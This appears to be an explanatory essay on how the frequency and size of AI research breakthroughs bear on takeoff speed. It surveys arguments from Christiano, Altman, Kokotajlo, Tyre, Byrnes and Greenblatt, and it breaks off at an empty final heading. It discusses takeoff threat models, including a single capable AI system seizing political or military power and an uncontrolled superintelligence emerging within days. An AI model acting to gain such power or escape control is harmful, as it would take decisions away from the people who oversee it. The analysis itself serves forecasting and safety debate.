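# How often AI research breakthroughs come, and what that means for the speed of AI takeoff

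## What timelines, takeoff and breakthroughs mean

AI takeoff is the transition from useful but limited AI to AI far beyond human ability. Some people who study it expect many visible steps, with each generation of AI changing research and the economy before a stronger one arrives. Others expect AI to stay limited until somebody finds a missing idea, and then to become very powerful within months or even days.

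Whether advanced AI arrives gradually or suddenly depends largely on breakthroughs, which for now can mean any research advances large enough to matter on their own. The number of breakthroughs the field still needs and how often they come affect when advanced AI arrives. Their size affects how sudden its arrival is, because a hundred small advances would show visible progress along the way, while one enormous advance might not. Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Past breakthroughs also provide a base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened before, which gives a first estimate of how likely it is in future.

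### Two separate questions

A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level, and it depends heavily on the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Leading forecasts are now far shorter. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Ege Erdil, one of the two speakers in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), has a longer timeline, with a median of 2040 for full automation.

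Takeoff concerns what happens on the way to the most powerful AI systems. In a gradual takeoff, AI is already transforming research or the economy well before those systems exist. In a sudden takeoff, very powerful AI appears with little such warning. The essay *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* recommends "gradual" and "sudden" over the older terms "slow" and "fast", which readers easily confuse with long and short timelines.

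Any timeline can go with either kind of takeoff, as four invented cases show.

| | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AI agents take over most programming in 2027 and most laboratory work on AI in 2028. Superhuman AI follows in 2030, in an economy that has already reorganised around its predecessors. | In 2028 a laboratory finds a new learning method and runs it in data centres it already owns. It has a superhuman system within weeks, while most firms still use AI as an assistant. |
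| **Long timeline** | Each improvement costs more than the last. AI does a tenth of office work by 2035 and half by 2050, and passes the best experts around 2065. | AI stalls for thirty years as a handy assistant. In 2058 a small team finds the idea that everyone else had missed. |

Beliefs about difficulty explain why some people expect long timelines and a gradual takeoff while others expect short timelines and a sudden one, though these pairings can look inconsistent to people who associate gradual change with an early start. Someone who thinks that every small improvement in AI is hard to achieve will expect a long wait and gradual progress. Someone who thinks that explosive growth requires only a low level of ability will expect AI to reach that level soon, before businesses have had time to put it to use.

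According to the essay's title, a gradual takeoff brings general AI (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) sooner than a sudden one, if the difficulty of building it is held fixed. Useful early systems speed up research, attract investment and free people to work on AI, and a world heading for a sudden takeoff lacks that help. One reader replied that the conclusion depends on what one holds fixed. Suppose AI half as difficult to build as general AI arrives in ten years in both worlds. In the sudden world, general AI follows at once. In the gradual world it would take five more years, and even if early systems halve that wait, general AI arrives after twelve and a half years instead of ten. The reader does not dispute that useful AI speeds up research, but the example shows that the claim about dates needs an extra assumption.

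### Christiano's test, and the quarrel over output

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed the best-known test of takeoff speed. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with an acceleration spread across a large firm or the wider economy, and thought the second more likely. To meet his test for the second, world output must double over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling must come before a two-year one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also reports this test.

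Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows at roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even a gradual takeoff would be the fastest expansion in history. To count as gradual, a takeoff must complete the four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as gradual, because any one-year doubling falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

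A second version of the test replaces world output with a measure of AI capabilities, which must double over four years before it first doubles in one year. This is closer to what people want to know, but it needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as the length of the tasks that an AI can finish. A test score out of 100 is unsuitable because it cannot double many times.

Some people reject output as the measure. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, AI starts at a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, then multiplies by five in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year, when output is only a fifth above its starting level.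 By Christiano's test this takeoff is sudden, even though AI grows at the same rate throughout.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, makes a deeper objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Kokotajlo argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could come years before economic growth picks up. Speeding up the whole economy takes AI that is cheaper than human workers, along with new products and the factories to make them, but a single very capable system might be enough to gain political or military power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add little to output.

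Kokotajlo cited the European empires as a precedent, since they held most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, long before world growth sped up markedly around 1850. A reader replied that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, so the acceleration had begun before 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supported the argument less than he had thought. The points about cost and delay hold without this precedent.

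A takeoff could fail the four-year doubling test merely by coming early, however much warning people had from weaker systems. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development did not slow. An economy growing at 3% a year would have almost no time for a four-year doubling before then. The looser definition, which requires only that AI is transforming research, avoids this problem, but nobody can tell from national accounts whether it has been met.

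### Smooth progress can still be quick

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from its continuity, or how smoothly it proceeds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes to days. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats continuity as a measure of surprise, so a takeoff is continuous if capabilities follow a trend that people could have extrapolated, even a very steep one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly distinguishes a fast takeoff, which needs only one trend that climbs quickly, from a discontinuous one, which needs a jump in capability or in its rate of growth.

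AI progress can be continuous and still fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. The post discusses a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. AI's abilities need not jump at any point in that sequence. Such a takeoff would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, and the blog's author had earlier called such takeoffs slow.

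A smooth curve also doesn't guarantee that people will experience progress as smooth. Christiano has long argued that progress is continuous. But in the interview discussed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that if superintelligence arrived as early as the following year, there was "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth.

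Progress could be continuous and this quick because of AI research automation, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Better AI then finds better algorithms, which make better AI. If that loop keeps accelerating with the hardware held fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research done so far quadruples efficiency. In the simplest model, the loop speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

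### Three senses of "breakthrough"

Arguments about takeoff often slide between three meanings of the word.

A breakthrough can be a change of paradigm, the basic approach that most frontier systems share. Today that approach is the large language model, a program that learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In this sense, an advance is a breakthrough if it changes which methods the field uses, even if performance doesn't improve sharply right away.

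A breakthrough can also be an advance that breaks a measured trend, which is called a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. If scores on a test had been rising by five points a year and a new method added twenty at once, the jump would equal four years of progress. The size is partly a matter of judgement, because it depends on how the old trend is extended.

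Finally, people use "breakthrough" for the last missing ingredient of general AI. The usual comparison is to nuclear weapons, where a chain reaction does not start until several pieces are in place together. Such a breakthrough would matter most if there were already an overhang, a stock of resources that a new method could use at once. With a hardware overhang, enough computers already exist to run many powerful AI systems as soon as someone writes the software. With a data overhang, the training material exists before anyone has an algorithm that can learn from it.

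The same advance can be a breakthrough in one sense and not in another. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design in which each word of a passage can draw directly on the others. Within a few years nearly every large language model used it, so it changed the paradigm. But its first published gain on the standard English-to-German translation test was a little over two points on a 100-point scale, in a field that was already improving every year. Nobody would have predicted the transformer's later influence from that gain alone.

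Reasoning models came closer to the reverse. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a selective American school mathematics exam with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which it had released four months earlier. This broke the trend on that exam, but it is more debatable whether the paradigm changed, because o1 was still a language model built on the transformer, though its style of training soon became standard.

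Until general AI exists, nobody can tell whether either advance was the last missing ingredient. If today's paradigm reaches general AI through greater scale and many small refinements, reasoning models may turn out to have been the last big ingredient. Their arrival in 2024 did not set off a sudden takeoff. A last ingredient produces a jump only if it works very well almost as soon as somebody finds it.

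### Three views of takeoff

One view is that short timelines favour a gradual takeoff. Only a few major breakthroughs can happen in a few years, so advanced AI that comes soon will probably be developed from today's methods, and people already use weaker systems based on them.

A rival view is that today's systems lack something essential, and that takeoff will be sudden once a researcher finds it. The computing power already built for current models would let the new method go very quickly from barely working to working extremely well.

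Others think the speed of takeoff depends more on automated AI research than on the size of any single breakthrough. If the returns to research are high enough, many small advances, most of them made by AI, could lead to superintelligence within a year or so.

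## The view that short timelines favour a gradual takeoff

Two arguments link short timelines with a gradual takeoff, and either could be right without the other. According to the fixed-difficulty argument, a gradual takeoff makes AGI come sooner, because useful early systems help people build the later ones. According to the overhang argument, reaching AGI early makes takeoff slower, because less spare computing power has built up by then. Supporters of the overhang argument usually add that the few companies now at the frontier could agree on a pace more easily than a larger group could later.

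### How early systems bring AGI closer

Christiano made the fixed-difficulty argument in 2018 under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The essay *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter* illustrates it with a graph of the pace of AI research over time, where the area under the line is the amount of research done so far. Reaching AGI requires roughly the same area whether takeoff is gradual or sudden. In a gradual takeoff the line climbs as weaker systems start to help with research, so it reaches that area sooner than in a sudden takeoff, where the line stays low.

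Suppose AGI needs 10 units of research, where a unit is what the field now does in a year. At a constant pace, that takes 10 years. Now suppose early AI raises the pace steadily, to 1 + 0.2*t* units a year after *t* years. The total after *t* years is *t* + 0.1*t*² units, which reaches 10 after about 6.2 years. By then research is only about 2.2 times as fast as it was at the start, so early AI can bring AGI forward by nearly four years without a dramatic speedup in research.

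Forecasting models behave the same way. Davidson reported in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that counting the work done by systems weaker than AGI made timelines shorter. The AI Futures Project made the opposite adjustment in its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025, when it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of a company's coding. This was a large part of why the model's date for that milestone moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032.

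### What has to stay the same

The argument assumes that AGI is equally difficult in both worlds, and some critics doubt that this comparison is useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a sudden takeoff, objected to it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate over Christiano's essay. He argued that the two sides do not share a date at which superintelligence comes within reach, because each side's date depends on its beliefs about how AI abilities grow. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects of AI to come later. In the worked example, if AGI takes 20 units of research in the gradual world and 10 in the sudden one, it arrives after exactly 10 years in both. If it takes more than 20 units in the gradual world, the gradual takeoff comes later.

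The essay originally qualified its claim with "all else being equal", and a reader asked what "all else" covers. If both worlds put the same total effort into research each year, early AI cannot make a difference. If only human effort is equal, AI's work counts as extra. If investors merely follow the same rules in both worlds, the money that early AI attracts counts as well. The author accepted the criticism and added the condition about difficulty to the title. Even that may not be enough, because one can just as well fix the date at which AI gets halfway, as the halfway example in the previous section showed.

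Stefan Schubert offered a counterexample. If AGI arrives tomorrow, the takeoff must be sudden, so the sudden takeoff has the shorter timeline. Another reader replied that Schubert was comparing worlds in which AGI is not equally difficult to build. If AGI arrives tomorrow, people already know enough to build it, whereas in a world with a gradual takeoff still ahead, they don't. The essay's author then distinguished "long" by most people's standards from "long" compared with the other kind of takeoff. If every small improvement is difficult, a gradual takeoff has a long timeline in the first sense but not the second, because a sudden takeoff cannot happen at all.

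This makes the claim defensible, but weaker than the title suggests. One reader proposed rewording it as "faster growth before takeoff means a shorter timeline", and another replied that this was almost trivial. The second reader was right, because covering the same distance at a faster pace takes less time.

Another objection is that extra funding adds nothing if companies in the sudden world are already spending all they can usefully spend. In the worked example, suppose half of the increase in pace comes from new money and half from AI's own work. Without the money, the pace after *t* years is 1 + 0.1*t*, and AGI arrives after about 7.3 years instead of 6.2. The gap closes completely only if AI's own work also adds nothing.

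The speed-up may also be hard for outsiders to see. A reader suggested that a laboratory progressing very quickly might not stop to turn its current model into products, since a better one would soon replace it. Research would then accelerate while the economy hardly changed, and the takeoff would look sudden by Christiano's output test.

### Why the claim does not reverse

The claim does not imply its converse, that takeoff will be gradual if AGI comes soon. Running the same arithmetic for three levels of difficulty shows why.

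| Research needed for AGI | Sudden takeoff (constant pace) | Gradual takeoff (early AI helps) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 units | 10 years | 6.2 years |
| 20 units | 20 years | 10 years |

The gradual takeoff arrives first in every row. But a forecaster who becomes convinced that AGI is two years away has mainly learned that AGI is easy to build, which points to the top row. Conditions in that row suit a sudden takeoff, because by the time AGI arrives, early AI has raised the pace of research by only a third and businesses have had almost no time to adopt it.

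Some researchers therefore expect shorter timelines to go with faster takeoffs. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons why longer timelines should bring slower takeoffs. The first is that greater difficulty lengthens both the wait and the takeoff. The second is that AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software is the quickest of these routes and probably the first that AI will automate, so if AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, software will probably drive a rapid takeoff. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra also argues that a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for AI that can automate science.

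### Altman's safest quadrant

The best-known version of the overhang argument comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, Altman preferred a gradual transition because it gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules. A passage quoted in the forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* sorts possible futures by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff, measured from the first AGI to its more powerful successors, is slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were "the safest quadrant". The reasoning was that short timelines make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang.

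A compute overhang builds up when chips get cheaper but AI software doesn't improve. A reader gave an example in the discussion of the 2024 essay *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*. Suppose investors ignore AI for twenty years while the cost of computing halves every two and a half years. Computing becomes 256 times cheaper, so what would have cost $7 trillion costs $27 billion. Whoever then finds the right method can immediately run it on an enormous scale. If people instead develop AI on the chips available at the time, they have to wait for more chips before each advance.

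This argument works well against stopping research and restarting it later. It is less convincing when research never stops and AGI takes longer simply because it is harder to build. In the discussion of Altman's statement, a reader pointed out that if AGI arrives very soon, companies will still be spending far less on computing than they could. They could then scale it up quickly, so a short timeline would leave a large overhang. Waiting would clearly make the overhang worse if a single unexpected insight were missing, because every year would add chips that could be used once it was found. But the reader had thought that many people in the debate doubted progress would come in such jumps.

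### The fuller case from outside OpenAI

Hadshar and Lintz, two researchers with no connection to OpenAI, tried to make the strongest case for Altman's position in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), though neither fully accepted it. They granted that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even safer, so their argument depends on a slow takeoff being easier to get if AGI comes soon.

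In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Hadshar and Lintz expected these conditions to worsen as profits attracted newcomers, laggards caught up and staff left to found rivals. AI also took so much computing that everyone could see who was developing it, which might not last. On the overhang, they feared a sudden jump in the supply of computing, from either new chip technology or a surge in investment. A ban on large training runs could have a similar effect by letting unused capacity accumulate.

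Hurrying still uses up time that people could spend preparing. But according to the reconstruction, a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to something they have seen. One reader guessed that a six-month pause now would mean losing three months later. In that case, pausing would be a net loss if a late month is worth more than two early ones. Another reader guessed that a late month is worth ten early ones for research on making AI safe.

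The most direct reply came from a reader who argued that companies can hurry AGI along but can't choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines what happens next. The reader imagined two worlds. In the first, the technology permits a sudden takeoff, safety is very difficult, and hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to nothing. In the second, computing power limits progress, safety is only tricky, and hurrying raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the worlds are equally likely, hurrying looks much better, but all of the benefit comes from the world in which Altman is already right about overhangs. One of the post's authors conceded that nobody can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff.

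### Which resource runs short

*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* raised another objection by contrasting the 2023 argument with Altman's reported plan to raise up to $7 trillion for making chips. Critics said that someone worried about too much computing power should not be adding to it. Defenders answered that the danger lies in idle chips, and that developers see problems as they scale up if companies use each new chip for AI straight away.

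Two thought experiments from that discussion show why reaching AGI sooner need not make takeoff slower. If a century of technical and intellectual progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. If everybody on Earth slept for twenty years, AGI would come twenty years later and takeoff would be no faster. So the effect of hurrying depends on which bottleneck people remove. Anyone who wants a slow takeoff and thinks chips are the main bottleneck should leave chips until last. A later addition to the essay reports that in 2025 OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion.

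In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, AI capability depends on money spent, computing per dollar and software efficiency, and takeoff starts when their combined effect reaches a fixed level. A company that reaches that level by spending more has worse software when it gets there, so more software improvements remain for AI to find quickly. A bigger training computer can also run more copies of the finished AI as researchers. If companies use up their room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff, the top speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. Many of the inputs are arbitrary, so only the direction of the effect is informative. Reaching takeoff early through better software slows it instead, provided the better software does not also let companies run many more copies.

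A critic replied that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, when it was doubling every couple of years as the world made more AI chips. Spending early gives that room less time to grow, which supports Altman's view.

### Whether the premises hold in 2026

There are still only a few companies at the frontier of AI. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five had been able to spend the billions of dollars that a leading model cost by the second quarter of 2026, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were setting the pace. That is about as small a group as anyone could hope for, although the same article says everyone in the industry feels they are in a race.

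The claim that all the companies that matter are Western is much harder to defend. Lintz had already retreated from it in January 2025, in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, which put China 3 to 12 months behind and judged it less likely that the United States could win a race alone and impose limits on others. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, were Chinese, though popularity there partly reflects low prices. Second Thoughts put the real gap at around eight months and thought Chinese progress might slow if the American leaders slowed, because Chinese developers draw on American models. If Chinese progress did not slow, an agreement among American companies alone would give them months rather than years of extra time.

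Waiting would probably not make coordination easier. Forethought expects an American company to lead if AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, but thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to lead if that happens in 2045. This supports Altman's point about coordination, though a 2027 date would leave very little time to negotiate.

Whether the overhang is low depends on whether it includes only idle chips or also chips that could be reassigned. Few chips are idle. According to Second Thoughts, the world's AI computing capacity had grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 and was doubling every seven months, yet demand was growing faster, and rents for four-year-old chips were rising. But a company that found a much better method could switch chips from serving customers to using that method, and it would have far more chips to switch than in 2023.

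Second Thoughts describes a conventional view that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity by 2030, after which computing capacity can't keep growing at its present rate. Until then, manufacturers can convert production from other chips, so if AGI arrived in 2027 or 2028, some production would be left to convert. Measured by this spare production, a short timeline has the larger overhang, as the reader of Altman's statement suspected.

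Altman said in an interview in India in early 2026 that "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," as reported in VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*.

### AGI soon, with little effect

Many people who are not very worried about AI expect AGI to come very soon but take a long time to change the world. The slides on Davidson's model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI itself improves around the human level, from impact takeoff, which is how fast its effect on the world grows. Regulation and slow adoption could hold back the impact for decades even if capabilities improved quickly.

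Planned Obsolescence separates the views with a hypothetical in which, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The views differ on how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Believers in a fast takeoff expect AI to improve its own software for some months and then deliver centuries' worth of technology within months or less. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI must also automate the physical work of making chips and machines, so the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated research would be modestly faster than human research or would only prevent a slowdown that was coming anyway. On this view, AGI might keep economic growth at 2% a year for a while longer, or add half a percentage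 point.

Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it. A milder AGI arrives earlier and is further from superintelligence, so people who use the milder definition will forecast a shorter timeline and a longer takeoff than others who expect superintelligence at the same time.

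## The view that one missing breakthrough would make takeoff sudden

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he called this a wild guess and said that nobody knows how to calculate the date. Eli Tyre, strategy director of the AI risk organisation Palisade Research, argued in *Eli's shortform feed* that takeoff would be completely different if one more breakthrough were needed rather than none.

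If no breakthrough is missing, developers already have the recipe, which is to train a transformer on internet text, apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, and add training data that other models write. Tyre expects successive models to progress from intern to junior developer, senior developer, researcher and eventually the best researcher of a generation. This might take only weeks or months inside one company, but models would not skip any of these levels. It would also need an expensive industrial process, which governments could regulate.

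If one breakthrough is missing, models might keep improving at particular tasks but remain unable to work through a scientific problem from start to finish until somebody tries the right idea. The first system to use that idea would be able to do the intellectual work of a human scientist, and it would also have every superhuman ability of earlier models. Tyre thinks the world could then go from useful but limited tools to an uncontrolled superintelligence within hours or days.

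### What the first complete system would inherit

Tyre says models are already superhuman in the breadth of their knowledge, the amount of text they can work with at once, and the speed at which they think. These abilities form an overhang because they are partly wasted until a system also gains whatever ability is missing. Tyre's example of a missing ability is continuous learning, which would let an AI revise its concepts as it works. One reader said that without it, models are always on their first day in the job, however many notes they keep.

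A made-up example shows why the overhang matters. Suppose a system's output as a scientist is the product of its scores for knowledge, speed and continuous learning, and a human expert scores 1 on each. A model that scores 10 for knowledge, 50 for speed and 0 for continuous learning has an output of 0. If a new method raised its learning score to 0.002, the model would match the expert. At 0.1, a tenth of the human level, its output would be 50 times the expert's.

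Because of the overhang, even a poor version of the missing ability would be powerful, but how suddenly that power arrives depends on how fast the versions improve, which the argument leaves open. Using the same figures, suppose each version of the new method learns ten times as well as the one before. The system would then go from a tenth of an expert's output to ten times an expert's output in two weeks if each new version takes a week, or in two years if each takes a year.

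A small team could start a sudden takeoff, because the idea would be the only thing missing. The first version might work badly, but if it did something no earlier model could, its developers would be tempted to try the idea on a bigger model or train it for longer. Tyre concludes that governments would find this kind of takeoff very hard to prevent, because it depends more on one researcher's insight than on anything large enough to monitor.

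The jump could also come soon, because nobody can tell how close a missing idea is. In October 2025, one forum writer put the chance at about 80% that LLMs (large language models) would fall well short of general intelligence. The writer also thought ten years was implausibly long to wait for a better approach, and that one simple addition to existing models might be enough. The writer described these views as guesses.

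### Byrnes's brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes (2025) defends a more extreme version of the view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He works on the safety of AI that would learn in roughly the way a human brain does, and he expects such AI to overtake LLMs. He doubts that LLMs will ever be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, though people do this without help from any other kind of mind.

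Byrnes bases his belief that a better method exists on the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The genome that specifies the whole brain is small. Yet the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah let people invent farming, computers and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers have not yet found. He guesses that anyone who found it could train human-level AI from scratch on a single gaming graphics chip, using a thousandth of the computing that went into leading LLMs in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then do the same.

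Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research over 0 to 2 years. A single training run might even be enough. He reasons that an LLM becomes useful quickly by imitating human writing, but it is unclear how to take it far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would instead have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far above the best humans. So by the time a brain-like AI does anything that LLMs can't, its designers will have solved nearly all of the hard problems.

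This takeoff doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks that an AI able to do excellent AI research would already be close to superintelligence, so self-improvement would only shorten the final stage. He also expects developers not to sell early versions, because their engineers could achieve more by improving the next one. Superintelligence would then appear in a world much like today's, making the takeoff about as sudden as possible. That could still be a long way off, since in June 2025 he put the new paradigm at "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

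Byrnes and Tyre reach similar conclusions from different premises. In Tyre's scenario, the new idea is added to existing models, so the first complete system starts with all their knowledge. Byrnes's AI starts with no knowledge and has to learn quickly. If the new method could not be combined with LLMs, Tyre's overhang of knowledge would be much less useful, but Byrnes's argument would be unaffected. If it could, developers would probably get useful hybrids early, which would weaken Byrnes's claim that nobody will notice the new paradigm until the end.

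Even some readers who share his doubts about LLMs question the timing. One wrote that neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's core algorithm without success, so it would be a reason to relax if LLMs failed to reach general intelligence. Another replied that experiments were getting cheaper. In 2025, a training run with roughly as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and this reader expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. Lower prices make a discovery easier, but the reader still put the chance of general AI within ten years at only about 20% if progress on LLMs stalled.

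### Thirty person-years or a million

Before the essay appeared, Byrnes had given a looser estimate of "dozens or hundreds of person-years" between the new paradigm's first important use and superintelligence, in a forum post. He contrasted it with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which automated researchers build ever better AI. In the scenario's October 2027, one company runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. Together they do about 1.6 million person-years of thinking that month (330,000 × 57 ÷ 12). Byrnes believed most of that work went towards inventing superintelligence, and he asked what all those researchers would be doing every day.

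One of the scenario's authors answered that the total is misleading, because many researchers working in parallel achieve much less than the same number of years worked one after another. If the 330,000 copies are worth only 100 researchers, each 50 times faster than the copies, the month's work equals about 250 years for a team of 100, or around 24,000 person-years. The team would also have only one month's computing for its experiments. Much of the effort would go into planning and interpreting those experiments, and much of the rest into ideas that led nowhere.

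Even at the top of Byrnes's later range, the two estimates still differ by a factor of about 800. The author defended the larger one by arguing that frontier AI research already took hundreds of person-years of relevant work each year, or perhaps a few thousand, and that the distance from the first importantly useful AI to superintelligence looked longer than one year's progress. After allowing for diminishing returns, the author put the minimum in the thousands of person-years and ranked Byrnes's scenario at about the 95th percentile for speed.

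This is a good estimate for LLMs, but Byrnes is talking about a different paradigm, and nobody has measured how much work that would take. A reader sympathetic to him suggested that LLM research is expensive because it proceeds by trial and error, with hundreds of top researchers making fairly slow progress. Better theory might make it much cheaper, but we can't tell from past spending on LLMs whether it would.

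### Why the first version might be poor

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI under human control, made the fullest reply in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt argued that developers get a poor version of a new method before they get a good one, and that the poor version would probably work best alongside LLMs and on a very large computing cluster. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use such a cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. By then the new paradigm would be famous, and people would have had some warning of the takeoff.

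Greenblatt also denied that a simple core must be quick to develop. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern LLM, but getting from that core to present performance took many years of research.

The comparison with AlphaZero is also weaker than it looks. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and some of them got close to the best players partly by imitating people. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled Go player to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much computing, even with AlphaZero's method. That would take a long time on one graphics chip, but a company with a large data centre could do it quickly. Around the level of the best humans, Greenblatt expected each tenfold increase in computing to improve general AI less than it improved Go programs.

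The brain's evolution is another reason to expect progress to come in several steps rather than all at once. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain's algorithm probably grew from many innovations that were each useful on their own. One reader imagined that there were 20, and that engineers might find a few, build an expensive or mediocre general AI, and then need years to find the rest. Another reader replied that engineers who copy a finished design may not follow the order in which it evolved. Someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually.

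Byrnes accepted that early versions would be poor but said this didn't affect his claim. He measures takeoff from when the new AI first does something impressive that LLMs can't do, and he thinks any serious obstacle to superintelligence would also prevent the AI from reaching that point. This makes his position more consistent but harder to test, because it fits a long period of weak results from brain-like AI as well as a short one.

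### Reasoning models and small-scale tests

Recent history gives the critics some support. Greenblatt called reasoning models arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of their period and thought they had arrived very smoothly. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023 and improved the method for at least ten months before announcing o1 in September 2024. The public saw a sharp rise in scores on a mathematics exam, and a takeoff that took ten months in private would also look sudden to outsiders.

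The transformer has a similar history. As another reader pointed out, the 2017 paper did not invent self-attention, its central mechanism. Several earlier papers had used it, and the 2017 paper showed that a model could work without the older components that had accompanied it. The research group Epoch AI also estimates that the transformer accounts for less than a quarter of the algorithmic progress since its publication. By that estimate, the remaining progress is more than three times the transformer's contribution, and most of it came without a single dramatic event, so it is hard to count in Yudkowsky's unit.

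Developers usually try a new method on small models first, which should also spread out its effects. Greenblatt conceded that the effects can instead arrive together, since companies start big training runs only occasionally and each run may combine many improvements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, helped more as the amount of computing grew, so a small test can understate what a method will do in a full-sized run. The finding concerns how well models predict text rather than general intelligence, but it weakens the idea that small tests would give a reliable warning.

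### Greenblatt's odds

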